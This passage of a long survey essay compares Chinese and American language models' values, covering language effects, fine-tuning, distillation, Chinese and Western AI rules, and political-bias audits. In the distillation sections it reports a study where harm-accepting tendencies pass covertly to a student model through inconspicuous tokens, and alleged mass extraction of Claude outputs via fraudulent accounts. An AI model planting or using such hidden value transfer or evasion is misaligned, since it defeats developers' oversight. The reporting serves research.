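| Qwen-3 | 6.3% | 29.5% | 4.1% | 9.2% |

All four models were more positive in Chinese, even about the United States, so part of the language effect may be a more positive style of writing. On China issues, the Chinese models averaged about 2 percentage points higher than the American models in English and about 10 points higher in Chinese. An English-only audit would have missed most of that difference.

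To summarise all six categories at once, Lim and Röttger used the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If *pᵢ* and *qᵢ* are the shares of two sets of texts in category *i*, and *mᵢ* is the average of the two, then

JSD = ½ Σ*pᵢ* log(*pᵢ*/*mᵢ*) + ½ Σ*qᵢ* log(*qᵢ*/*mᵢ*)

The result is 0 when the two sets have identical shares and grows as the shares diverge. It averaged 0.0663 between languages and 0.0559 between origins, so language mattered only about 1.2 times as much as origin. On most US issues, origin mattered more.

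Subject matter probably explains much of the gap between 1.2 and five. Lim and Röttger chose issues on which the two governments often disagree, where a builder's country is most likely to matter, while most of the topics in *Clash of Languages* are not specifically about China or the United States. The measures and the number of languages also differ, so neither ratio should be taken as a general rule about language and origin.

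### Bribes and private lies in Mandarin

Moral dilemmas are closer to advice than essays about Taiwan are. In May 2026, Powdthavee (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?*, reported two studies in which six models rated how acceptable an action was, from 1 to 5, in nine languages. Some dilemmas were institutional, such as paying an official for a permit or evading tax. Others were interpersonal, such as deceiving someone in private or choosing between loyalty and honesty. One analysis compared DeepSeek-V3 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3. These are the average ratings from the first study:

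| Dilemmas | DeepSeek | Four Western models |
|---|---|---|
| Institutional, in Mandarin | 2.36 | 2.84 |
| Institutional, in English | 2.71 | 2.94 |
| Interpersonal, in Mandarin | 2.12 | 1.79 |

In the first study, DeepSeek was stricter about institutions, especially in Mandarin, and more lenient about private life. In the second study, which used a partly new set of dilemmas, it was again stricter on institutional questions in Mandarin, but the difference on interpersonal ones was close to zero and could easily have been chance. The leniency in the first study is therefore not dependable evidence that DeepSeek would be more willing to let the son keep his mother's diagnosis from her.

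Powdthavee suggests that DeepSeek's strictness comes from the moderation of politically sensitive subjects such as corruption. The studies did not test this, and DeepSeek was the only Chinese model in them. In the first study, language by itself explained less than 0.2% of the variance in the ratings.

### How far the political findings apply to personal advice

The effect is probably weaker on family questions. A government that scripts the news produces thousands of articles with the same message in nearly the same words, which is easy for a model to learn. In CulturaX, state-scripted text was concentrated in documents about leaders and institutions, while documents about football and the weather matched it at about the ordinary rate. Chinese writing about sick parents, by contrast, comes from many people who disagree with each other, as patients and relatives do in hospitals, so it probably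 teaches a model several conflicting views.

Most of the results on values fit this expectation. Haslett and colleagues found that prompt language had only modest effects on survey answers. In the audit of advice to users in ten countries, switching language moved Claude and Gemini in opposite directions. Some dilemmas in Powdthavee's second study left the state of the institutions unclear, and among these, the two whose ratings varied least across languages were about favouring relatives over merit.

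One experiment on personal advice did find a clear language effect. In July 2025, Jia, Lam and Wang (2026), in *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses*, showed GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 a message from a friend who had no energy and could not concentrate. They asked how likely the model would be to recommend a therapist, from 0 to 100, and collected 200 answers per model in each language:

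| Model | English | Chinese | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.2 | 72.3 | 8.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 70.0 | 46.1 | 23.9 |

The 35-point gap between GPT-4o in English and DeepSeek in Chinese reflects both the model and the language. Switching models accounts for about 19 points, averaged over both languages, and switching language accounts for about 16, averaged over both models. Someone who compared only those two cases could wrongly attribute the whole gap to national origin. Here the choice of model mattered at least as much as the language, unlike in the political studies.

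The experiment used a single message, and its prompts told the models to answer as people from China or the United States would, so it measured imitation more than the models' default answers. DeepSeek also rated the friend's depression at 40 in all 200 of its Chinese answers, which suggests that little in the prompt affected its rating. Still, the direction of the language effect is believable, because Jia and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who speak both languages were also more positive about mental health issues when they read about them in English.

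A model may give different advice when asked in another language, but that advice may not be closer to what speakers of the language would give. Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, asked 13 open-weight models whether actions were permissible and compared the answers with human judgements collected separately in six languages. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the models scored 0.75 in English, 0.62 in Chinese and 0.32 in Hindi. On another set of dilemmas, the models matched Chinese annotators' judgements best when they answered in Russian.

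### Why a shared language effect counts against origin

If ChatGPT and DeepSeek both told the son to wait when he wrote in Mandarin, and both told him to be honest with his mother when he wrote in English, the advice would depend on the language he used and not on the app. The builder's country could not explain the difference between the two answers, because each builder's model would have given both. Many people could still conclude that Chinese and American models have different values, because most people in China write in Chinese and most Americans write in English.

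China would still have influenced the advice in this example, through the people who wrote the Chinese text and the officials who decided what stayed online. That influence would reach any model trained on the text, whether the company that built it was in California or in Hangzhou, where DeepSeek is based.

A shared language effect also does not rule out a separate effect of origin. In both languages, DeepSeek was less likely than GPT-4o to recommend a therapist, which language cannot explain. The developer's country could explain it, but so could the way DeepSeek fine-tuned this particular model.

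## Fine-tuning and copying from other models

Fine-tuning gives a company more direct control over a model's values than pretraining does. In experiments, training on example answers changed models' stances quickly, while training on ratings often changed them less. Fine-tuning could make Chinese and American models differ, but it could also make them more alike, because developers in both countries can use the same public examples and may train on the outputs of each other's models.

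### How fine-tuning sets a priority

The simplest method is to train the network on example answers, using the same procedure as in pretraining. If most examples about a sick parent advise telling her, the network learns to write that advice.

Ratings work less directly. The company trains a reward model, a second network that scores replies, to predict which of two replies raters will prefer. The usual formula is named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, give it in this form:

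*P*(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B))

Here *r*_A and *r*_B are the scores of the two replies. If a share *p* of raters prefers A, the reward model learns a gap of *r*_A − *r*_B = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)).

Suppose reply A tells the son that his mother should hear her diagnosis and decide for herself, while reply B tells him to wait with his sisters. If 70% of raters prefer A, A's score minus B's is ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. If 40% prefer A, the difference is ln(0.4/0.6) = −0.41, so B has the higher score.

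The company then trains the language model to write replies that score well, while limiting how far it moves from its starting point. By a formula that Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, set out, this multiplies the odds of A over B by e^(β × gap), where β is higher the harder the company trains. For a model that starts out equally likely to give either reply, the results are:

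| Raters who prefer A | Reward gap | Model gives A (β = 1) | Model gives A (β = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.85 | 70% | 93% |
| 40% | −0.41 | 40% | 23% |

Two companies that differ only in whom they hire as raters could therefore produce models that usually give opposite advice, even though the raters are fairly divided. Guidelines could prevent this by specifying which reply all raters should prefer.

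Written principles, such as Claude's constitution or the Swiss charter, influence a model through whoever applies them. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models*, had three models judge whether replies complied with OpenAI's published model specification. The judges agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.42), often because they interpreted the same rule differently. When a document requires both honesty and kindness, the judge's priorities may still determine what the son hears.

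### When values change

Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained versions of Llama 3, an American model, and Qwen3, a Chinese one, on the same public examples. They saved copies of each model during training and asked each copy 550 questions on 11 topics, including immigration and abortion. GPT-4o classified the replies as supportive, neutral or opposed.

Training on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, made both models more neutral about immigration, while training on Alpaca, a set of artificial instructions and answers, made both more supportive. With WildChat, the smaller Llama model's share of neutral answers rose by 38 percentage points and was already near its peak after 9% of the training. A Chinese company that used WildChat would be training its model on an American model's answers, even if it only wanted the model to follow instructions.

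Further training on two popular sets of ratings changed the models' stances much less. Bhatia and colleagues think this is because the preferred and rejected replies mostly expressed similar values and differed in style. Calling this drift "minimal" understates it, though, because support for climate action still rose by 20 and 27 points under two of the three training methods. When the researchers trained the models on pairs of replies they had written to take opposite sides, one method shifted stances considerably and another hardly at all.

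So the rater example is possible but not typical. Raters' views about family can affect the model only if the replies they compare give different advice about family. If both replies advise telling the mother but one is better written, raters in Guizhou and Ohio may well choose the same one.

Fine-tuning also doesn't erase what a model learned earlier. Christian and colleagues had ten reward models, built on either Llama or Gemma (both American), rank one-word answers to a question about the best thing in the world. Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement and freedom higher, while Gemma-based ones ranked words about love and relationships higher. They found the same difference in the pretrained Llama and Gemma models. When they trained new reward models on identical ratings, it took roughly 100,000 comparisons to bring the Llama-based and Gemma-based rankings close together.

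In a smaller follow-up, a reward model built on Qwen favoured relationship words even more than Gemma did, and the same amount of data did not close the gap. This fits the stereotype of a collectivist China, but the result comes from only one Chinese model, tested on one-word answers in English. Its top choices also included "Create", "Learning" and "help", which have little to do with family. Llama and Gemma are both American, so something other than the builder's country must explain the difference between them.

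Fine-tuning can also exaggerate a majority. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, fine-tuned three models on survey answers that matched the majority view of one of two American groups, such as Democrats and Republicans. They varied one group's share of the answers from 0% to 100%. On subjects covered in training, every model sided with the larger group more often than that group's share of the answers. On other subjects, the models moved the same way, but less.

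A second round of training on balanced example answers brought a partisan model back to neutral, but training on balanced ratings that compared replies left most of its leaning in place. A developer in Seoul who wants to change Qwen's values would therefore probably do better to write new example answers than to collect ratings.

None of these experiments varied the raters' nationality. Liu, Xu and colleagues' design could do so with Chinese and American raters as the two groups and questions about parents, marriage and illness.

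### Whether harmlessness training makes models look American

Haslett and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning helps explain why models from both countries answer the MFQ-2 more like Americans. Companies commonly train models to be helpful, honest and harmless. Avoiding harm is closely related to care, which Americans valued more than Chinese participants did. Training a model to be harmless could therefore make it look American, even if the company didn't intend it.

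Harmlessness training would also explain why Chinese and American models rated care equally highly. But care accounts for only about a third of the models' American lean on that questionnaire, so this training can't explain most of it. It also doesn't clearly explain why the models answer like Americans about casual sex and homosexuality on the World Values Survey. It could explain their disapproval of corporal punishment, but only if the company or its raters had already decided that hitting a child counts as harm. Haslett and colleagues acknowledge this.

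Pretraining may also contribute to the high care scores. Christian and colleagues found that reward models built on Gemma ranked words about care higher than reward models built on Llama did.

Ma and colleagues go further and call models' values "engineered, not cultural", but they compared finished models and did not test how training had affected any of them.

A better test would be to give the MFQ-2 to copies of a Chinese and an American model before and after harmlessness training. Researchers would first have to teach the pretrained copies to answer with a number. If care scores rose in both models while loyalty and authority scores stayed the same, the argument would be much stronger.

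A rater told to prefer the less harmful reply to the son's question still has to decide which harm is worse, because either reply could harm his mother.

### What Chinese companies may have copied

Companies routinely use distillation on their own models, training a small, cheap student model on the answers of a larger teacher model. The dispute is over whether Chinese companies have done this with American models without permission.

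OpenAI alleged in early 2025 that DeepSeek had trained on outputs from GPT models. Haslett and colleagues note that DeepSeek's model sometimes identified itself as GPT-4. This is weak evidence for the allegation, because a model could also learn to do this from ChatGPT conversations that people posted online.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, makes a more detailed accusation. It alleges that three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude:

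| Company | Exchanges | What the company mainly sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Coding, tool use, data analysis and computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use |

Anthropic attributes the accounts to the companies based on internet addresses, payment patterns and data attached to the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It did not publish the underlying records with the post. Anthropic also has an interest in the conclusion, because it competes with all three companies and uses the accusation to argue for limits on exports of advanced chips to China.

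Personal advice is not among the listed targets. The most relevant target is grading, because DeepSeek allegedly had Claude score answers the way a reward model does. If DeepSeek trained on those scores, an American model was in effect one of its raters.

A second accusation followed in July 2026, when Michael Kratsios, a White House technology official, alleged that Moonshot had used large-scale distillation of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to build Kimi K3 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Randy Xia, who works at Moonshot, replied that Fable had come out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that copying it in time would have been a Guinness world record (华尔街见闻, a Chinese financial news site, *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*). Outside researchers pointed to the lack of evidence, and some credited K3's own technical innovations (Shen,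 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

Xia's dates make it very unlikely that Moonshot built K3 mainly from Fable's answers, but they don't rule out a late round of fine-tuning on Fable or earlier training on older Claude models. Anthropic says MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

### What a student model inherits

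A student model can pick up its teacher model's values from answers that have nothing to do with values. Liu, Xu and colleagues had teachers with partisan or other slants answer sets of 5,000 ordinary questions, including school mathematics problems, and trained smaller models on the answers. In every combination they tried, the students leaned towards their teacher's group when asked for opinions. The effect was weakest in the Qwen student.

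Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, tested something closer to a choice between values. They trained two copies of Qwen3-32B on 22 short scenarios, one copy to avoid risks to people and the other to accept them for the sake of a goal. Both copies then answered the same science and reasoning questions, and only correct answers went into the students' training. Afterwards the students faced business decisions in which meeting a goal risked harming someone. The table shows how often they avoided the harm:

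| Student | Harm-avoiding teacher | Harm-accepting teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (China) | 58.7% | 31.0% |
| Granite-4.1-8B (United States) | 51.5% | 28.1% |

An American student model picked up a Chinese teacher model's leaning by training on its correct answers to science questions. Much of the effect came from about 2% of the words or pieces of words, at points where the two teachers would have continued differently. When Tang and Yen left these out of the training, the gap fell from 23.5 points to 9.5 for Granite and from 27.7 to 19.6 for Qwen. A company reading through its teacher model's answers would be unlikely to notice these words.

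The effect was much weaker with teachers from the French company Mistral, and Granite hardly changed. Even with the Qwen teachers, the students' tendency to help with harmful requests didn't consistently follow the teacher's. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) likewise found that distillation keeps some behaviours and changes others. *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models* (2026) makes the general point that a student can perform well and still differ from its teacher in many predictions.

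The alleged 150,000 exchanges with DeepSeek are 30 times the 5,000 questions that were enough in Liu, Xu and colleagues' experiment. But their student models were small, each had only one teacher, and the teachers had deliberately strong leanings. A commercial model learns from far more varied material, which could dilute any one teacher's influence.

Distillation is therefore a plausible reason for Chinese models to resemble American ones, but shared English text and shared public examples could have the same effect without it. Haslett and colleagues point out that distillation also doesn't explain why the American teacher models lean towards American values.

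### How much American companies differ

A gap between one American and one Chinese model is weak evidence of a national difference if American companies' models also disagree with each other. Zhang and colleagues measured disagreement among American models by asking 12 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI more than 300,000 artificial questions, each of which set two values against each other. They drew the values from a list of 3,307 that Claude had expressed in real conversations.

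One question was whether an internet provider should charge poor rural customers less than rich urban ones. Claude Opus 4 argued strongly for the lower price, while GPT-4.1 stressed profitability. Other models scored each reply from 0 (strongly against a value) to 6 (strongly for it), and the researchers measured disagreement by the standard deviation across the 12 models.

On more than 220,000 questions, nearly three-quarters of the total, at least two models differed meaningfully. On more than 70,000, some models favoured a value that others opposed. These figures overstate disagreement in ordinary use, since the researchers wrote the questions to provoke conflict. Twelve models also form 66 pairs, and only one pair has to differ for a question to count.

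Some differences between models varied by company. On the questions with the most disagreement, Claude models put more weight on ethical responsibility and intellectual integrity, while OpenAI's models put more weight on efficiency. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok more often stressed emotional depth and connection. The researchers found no clear pattern by company for personal growth and wellbeing, which matter in many requests for advice.

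Claude models did most of the scoring, and the list of values came from Claude's own conversations, so the test may describe Claude's priorities better than other models'. Zhang and colleagues also can't say how much of the variation comes from written specifications rather than pretraining or other choices. *Brief explorations in LLM value rankings*, which reused the data, found that a model's ranking of values only sometimes predicted its behaviour on other questions.

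Models from the same company also differ. Anthropic has compared the values that different Claude models express, for example on a scale from emotional warmth to rigour, and notes that each model had slightly different character training.

The fewer companies an audit tests, the larger a national difference must be for the audit to detect it. Suppose companies within each country typically differ from their national average by an amount *s*, and an audit tests *n* companies per country. The standard error of the gap between the two national averages is then *s*√(2/*n*). To be statistically significant at the 5% level, the gap must exceed about 4.3*s* with two companies per country, but only about 1.5*s* with five. Most audits of advice have tested one or two Chinese companies, so they could detect only a very large national difference.

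### Why Kimi K3 might differ from DeepSeek

When Pakes asked about the worker in Shenzhen, none of Kimi K3's five replies made her own wishes the deciding factor, while all five of DeepSeek's did. This difference is unlikely to be luck. The other models made her wishes decisive in 18 of 20 replies, and if K3 shared that 90% rate, five replies in a row without it would happen about once in 100,000 tries. But zero out of five is also consistent with a true rate as high as 45%, so K3 might well give that answer sometimes.

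Pakes suggests that K3 may have learned less from other companies' models. But Anthropic attributes over 20 times as many exchanges to Moonshot as to DeepSeek, which gave the more "American" replies. Those exchanges mostly concerned coding, came before K3's release and may not have affected its advice. Pakes didn't test Claude, so the results don't show whether copying it would have made K3 more likely to tell the woman that the choice was hers.

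Pakes also guesses that K3 would sound like other models after further tuning. Bhatia and colleagues' results make this less likely if Moonshot tunes K3 only on ordinary ratings, but training on new example answers could change it quickly. Anyone with the published weights and access to a later version could check by asking both Pakes's question.

The remaining explanation is that the difference came from Moonshot's own examples, raters or instructions. This fits the experiments best, because fine-tuning can change a model's priorities without making it less capable. There is no direct evidence for it, since Pakes had no information about whom Moonshot hired or what it told them. Even if it is right, it would only explain a difference between two Chinese companies. Negru and colleagues similarly suggest that Qwen and DeepSeek differ because DeepSeek may have had a more international public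 in mind.

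## Regulation and political topics

A country can also influence a model through law, because companies must train and filter their models to comply. Chinese law strongly affects answers about politics, the topic on which Chinese and American models differ most clearly. Its effect on advice about parents, marriage or illness is much less certain. The Chinese rules that cover such advice are new and resemble American ones, and no published test seems to have measured their effects.

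### What Chinese law requires

China's main rules on chatbots are the Interim Measures of 2023. Article 4 requires providers to obey the law, respect social morality and adhere to the "core socialist values", according to the translation in Digital Watch's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. The measures also forbid content that endangers national security, subverts state power or undermines national unity.

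The core socialist values are an official list of twelve: prosperity, democracy, civility, harmony, freedom, equality, justice, the rule of law, patriotism, dedication, honesty and friendliness. They don't settle what to tell the son whose mother has cancer, because honesty could favour telling her the diagnosis and his sisters' plan to keep it from her could be defended as harmony.

A technical standard turns the rule into a pass-or-fail test. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), by CEIAS, a Slovak think tank that studies Asia, describes the 2024 version and its successor, in force since November 2025. Before launching a public service, a company submits 2,000 test questions covering violations of socialist values, discrimination, commercial violations, infringement of other people's rights, and unreliable answers. The model must handle at least 90% of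 them acceptably, either by refusing or by answering within approved limits. It may refuse no more than 5% of the harmless questions. The company must also keep a list of at least 10,000 keywords. By November 2025, 611 services and 306 apps had completed registration.

The 5% limit should discourage companies from making models that refuse too much. But if 4% of the harmless questions concerned strikes, protests or religion, a model could refuse all of those and still pass. CEIAS thinks companies probably write the harmless questions themselves, in which case they can also choose easy ones.

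### Chinese rules on AI companions

On 10 April 2026, five Chinese government bodies published rules on services that imitate a human personality (Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*). The rules took effect on 15 July. According to *中國施行AI擬人互動服務管理辦法* (2026), a report by the Hong Kong news agency 香港中通社, they cover sustained emotional interaction, such as companionship and emotional support, but not customer service, question answering, work assistance, education or research that involve no such interaction. The rules would probably not apply if the son asked a general chatbot about his mother once, but they would if he asked an AI companion that he talks to every night.

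Some of the banned conduct is political, such as inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, but the rules also cover private life. Providers may not flatter users excessively or encourage emotional dependence in ways that damage their real relationships, and they may not use emotional manipulation to lead users into unreasonable decisions (郭, *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行* (2026)). Services must also give a reminder to people who have chatted for more than two hours and intervene when a user is in extreme distress (Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026)). Minors may not be offered AI romantic partners or virtual relatives (Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026)).

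The clause on real relationships could plausibly change advice. A cautious company might train its companion to urge reconciliation whenever a wife describes an unhappy marriage. But a company could also comply by making the companion less quick to agree with her, as Anthropic tried to do with Claude for its own reasons. Companies can also remove features rather than decide how they should advise users. Xinhua reports that the major Chinese platforms Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao announced around the time the rules took effect that they were suspending their AI agent features.

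### American and European rules

The closest American counterpart to Article 4 is an executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Under the order, developers should not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma.

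The order covers only what the government buys, so a company may sell a different model to everyone else, though it might prefer to train one model for both markets. Even if it did, the order would give little guidance on the son's question, because neither honesty with a patient nor loyalty to a family is a partisan value in the United States.

State laws address personal advice more directly. A California law in force since January 2026 requires companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. The chatbots must also remind users known to be minors, at least every three hours, that they should take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. New York has had a similar law since November 2025. In August 2025 Illinois banned companies from offering therapy by AI, though licensed therapists may still use AI for administrative work. A chatbot in Chicago could therefore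 discuss the mother's diagnosis with the son but could not present itself as his therapist.

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems from using manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's decisions and are likely to cause significant harm. It also bans them from exploiting someone's age, disability or poverty to the same effect. Since August 2026, companies have also had to make sure people know they are dealing with a machine, unless it is obvious. Software meant for diagnosis or treatment can face stricter requirements as a medical device.

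On personal advice, the three sets of rules similarly aim to prevent manipulation, dependence or harm to people in crisis. None addresses whether a daughter should marry against her parents' wishes. The larger legal difference is that only China requires chatbots offered to the general public to uphold an official list of values. If law makes Chinese and American models differ, they should differ most on politics.

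### How a rule reaches an answer

LMU's *The other side of AI safety*, from the University of Munich, describes several points at which a company can control what a model tells people. Take a question about 1989, when Chinese troops killed protesters around Tiananmen Square in Beijing:

1. The company can delete pages about the killings before pretraining, so the model knows less about them.
2. In fine-tuning, it can reward refusals or the official account.
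3. In the app, hidden instructions can tell the model to avoid the subject.
4. A filter can block the question or delete the answer.

ChinaTalk's *Censorship’s Impact on China’s Chatbots* predicted that models that pass registration would combine fine-tuning with keyword filters. A keyword filter can block a harmless sentence that contains a banned name and miss a hostile one that doesn't. Fine-tuning can teach a model to recognise a subject in any wording, but the model may then treat related subjects the same way.

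Only the first two steps change the weights, so a downloaded model run elsewhere may answer questions that the company's own app blocks. The Interim Measures also exempt developers who don't offer a service to the public in China, but this exemption doesn't change weights that a company trained with Chinese registration in mind. CEIAS cites a study that found censorship in DeepSeek-R1 itself, even when the model was run locally.

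The new owner can train the model further. On 31 October 2026, the company Interpretic AI released a version of Qwen3.8-27B with the political censorship removed, according to *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026). Such changes are often incomplete. In *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, Ozerov (2026) tested some modified Qwen models for the American company Vals AI and found that they endorsed official positions less often, but the original views could still appear.

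China could also change what its companies release. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called for open-source development and for AI to remain secure and controllable. Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the government has not yet decided how to balance these two goals.

Official Chinese positions also appear in models that no Chinese regulator has approved. *Europe, we have a problem* (Mendès France, 2026) collected more than 4,400 answers from models that European companies offer. When asked in Chinese about the detention camps in Xinjiang, the French model Mistral Medium denied their existence in 69 of 70 answers. When asked in French and English, it did so in none of ten answers. State media in the training data could explain this, as could training on answers from Chinese models. Finding an official Chinese position in a model therefore does not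 show that Chinese law required the model's builder to put it there.

### Tests of political answers

Vals AI published the broadest recent test in October 2026. Ozerov asked models hundreds of open questions about sensitive Chinese subjects in five languages, then scored the answers from −1 (least pro-China) to 1 (most pro-China). An answer counted as pro-China if it agreed with official positions, described the Chinese government positively "from a Western liberal-democratic perspective", or favoured government authority.

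The main chart shows 25 models, ten of them Chinese, apparently ordered from most to least pro-China. The first six are Chinese: DeepSeek R1, Qwen3.8 Max, Hy4 Preview, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3. The South Korean Solar Pro 4 is seventh, and the American Laguna S 2.1 is tenth, ahead of two Chinese models, Ling 3.1 Flash and MiMo V2.6 Pro. The last eleven are all from outside China.

The ten Chinese models come from nine companies, which makes this much better evidence about national origin than an audit of advice that tests only DeepSeek. It also shows how much Chinese companies differ. When asked whether China violates human rights, GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller model from Zhipu, answered "Yes" and listed who had documented the violations.

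Ozerov found that most recent Chinese models rarely refuse and more often endorse the official position. Telling a model that a US company was using it generally made it less pro-China, and so did running Chinese models inside coding-agent software. Forcing yes-or-no answers sometimes changed the results substantially, and the models then reasoned more about which answer was expected.

Aleph Alpha, a German company, published a test of 967 sensitive questions on 28 September 2026. They covered Taiwan, Xinjiang, human rights, internet censorship and similar subjects. Aleph Alpha's scoring system sorted answers by whether they gave a balanced explanation, repeated the official position, evaded the question or refused. Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026), a Czech report on the test, gives these results:

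| Models | Balanced answers |
|---|---|
| Six Chinese models | 17% to 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (United States) | 70% |
| Mistral Small (France) | 92% |

Aleph Alpha competes with these companies and sells "sovereign" AI to governments, so it gains if customers distrust Chinese models. It published its method and example answers, so others can check them. The test questions were hand-picked because they were sensitive in China, so 17% to 41% is not an estimate of how often these models are balanced overall. On general questions unrelated to China, their answers were mostly balanced.

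How often a model refuses depends heavily on the questions it is asked. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused about two-thirds of Aleph Alpha's questions. On the prompts in the *Model Audit*, many of which concern leaders of other countries, it refused 22.5%, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 23.8%.

An older study, Zhang's *Sensitive Prompts and Cultural Contexts* (2025), compared the companies' own chatbots, three of them Chinese (DeepSeek, Doubao and Ernie) and two American (ChatGPT and Claude). Zhang asked each one the same questions about political dissent, territory, censorship and surveillance, and relations between the United States and China. Zhang recorded each answer's tone and framing, and whether the chatbot answered, refused or changed the subject.

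All three Chinese chatbots refused to describe the Tiananmen protests or say how many people died, while both American ones gave a history and a range of estimates. The chatbots disagreed less when Zhang asked how the Communist Party had improved living standards, a topic on which many outsiders also accept the official position. ChatGPT's answer was positive, like those of the Chinese chatbots, and Claude's was balanced.

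Most tests find that models' answers also depend on the language of the question. In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), 15 of 17 models took measurably different positions on Taiwan's sovereignty in Chinese and English. Ozerov found the same pattern across topics, with much larger gaps in Chinese models than in American ones. By contrast, a 2025 audit by NewsGuard, an American company that rates news sites, found that five Chinese models behaved almost identically in English and Mandarin. But the audit used only ten false claims, too few to detect a moderate difference.

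### Whether models favour particular countries

If models simply took their own country's side, a Chinese model would prefer China's account of a dispute and a Russian model Russia's. Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025), in *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, tested this with 109 historical events, each with a neutral description and two opposing national views. The model chose one view, both or neither. Fourteen events set the United States against China, and each model judged them three times:

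| Model | American view | Chinese view | Both equally correct | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (United States) | 81.0% | 19.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (United States) | 28.6% | 23.8% | 42.9% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5 72B (China) | 31.0% | 21.4% | 38.1% | 9.5% |
| GigaChat-Max (Russia) | 71.4% | 14.3% | 14.3% | 0% |

Qwen's answers were much closer to Llama's than Llama's were to GPT-4o-mini's. The Russian model favored the American view over the Chinese one, and chose it over the Soviet one in 64% of answers. National origin therefore predicted these choices poorly.

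Each row covers only 42 answers, and Qwen's apparent preference for the American view is 13 answers against nine. The researchers did not establish which view of each event was better supported, so a model that picked the more accurate statement each time would also look biased. When they told the models to answer as a Chinese patriot, all four chose the Chinese view at least 92% of the time.

Chatbots also criticise Western leaders more than autocrats, according to Euronews' *Studie* (2026). This would be surprising if American models simply had a pro-Western bias.

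The Center for AI Safety's *AI Values Dashboard* asks more directly. It makes a model choose, for every pair of countries, which one's growing influence it would welcome more and which it trusts more to be a force for good. It asks in both orders and converts the wins to a score like those that rank chess players:

score = 1500 + 400 × *s* / ln(10)

Here *s* is the country's estimated strength, and a 100-point lead means the model would pick that country about 64% of the time. DeepSeek V4 Pro is the only Chinese model tested. The dashboard drops refusals and offers no neutral option. When Khan and colleagues gave GPT-4o a neutral option in a similar test, it stopped ranking countries altogether.

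### Whose position counts as neutral

Chinese state media object broadly to Western criticism of Chinese models. China Daily's *Dividing AI into 'virtuous' West, 'sinister' others risky algorithm* (2026) lists security incidents involving American models and complains that Western writers judge the same fault more harshly when a model is Chinese. 任 (2026), in *Westliche Kritik hält Chinas KI-Aufstieg nicht auf*, says the criticism is meant to protect Western suppliers. Neither article examines how political tests score answers, but their complaint suggests a more precise objection, that the tests treat a Western position as neutral and count any distance from it as bias.

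Vals AI's definition is open to this objection because it explicitly uses a Western perspective to judge descriptions of the Chinese government. ChatGPT's positive answer about living standards could count as pro-China under that definition, even if every statement in it were true. Zhang's example of a "balanced" answer on Tiananmen has the same problem, since few Chinese officials would call it balanced. The answer states that the protest is believed to have led to thousands of deaths and that denying responsibility can help preserve a political monopoly.

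The objection applies most strongly to questions of judgement, such as whether stability matters more than free elections, and much less to questions of fact. Whether the Chinese army killed protesters in 1989 does not depend on one's political philosophy, and people of any political view can recognise a refusal to answer. Researchers could reduce the problem by scoring accuracy separately from attitude, and by having Chinese and American raters judge the same answers about both governments.

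CEIAS's test largely avoids the problem because it measures whether a model brings up China when given a question about Estonia, not whether the answer is favourable to China. A harsh attack on the United States would score zero unless it used Beijing's language.

### Subjects close to politics

To find out how far political training spreads, CEIAS asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions about each of 37 countries and territories in April 2026. The questions ranged from food and geography to elections, corruption, protests and religious freedom. Claude scored each answer from 0 (any mention of China is relevant) to 3 (the answer barely addresses the country and resembles official Chinese rhetoric). When asked how Australia views the international order, for instance, Kimi K2.5 soon turned to China's peaceful development under the Communist Party.

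The table shows how often answers on the ten worst topics scored 2 or 3, leaving out answers about Taiwan itself:

| Model | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% |
| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% |
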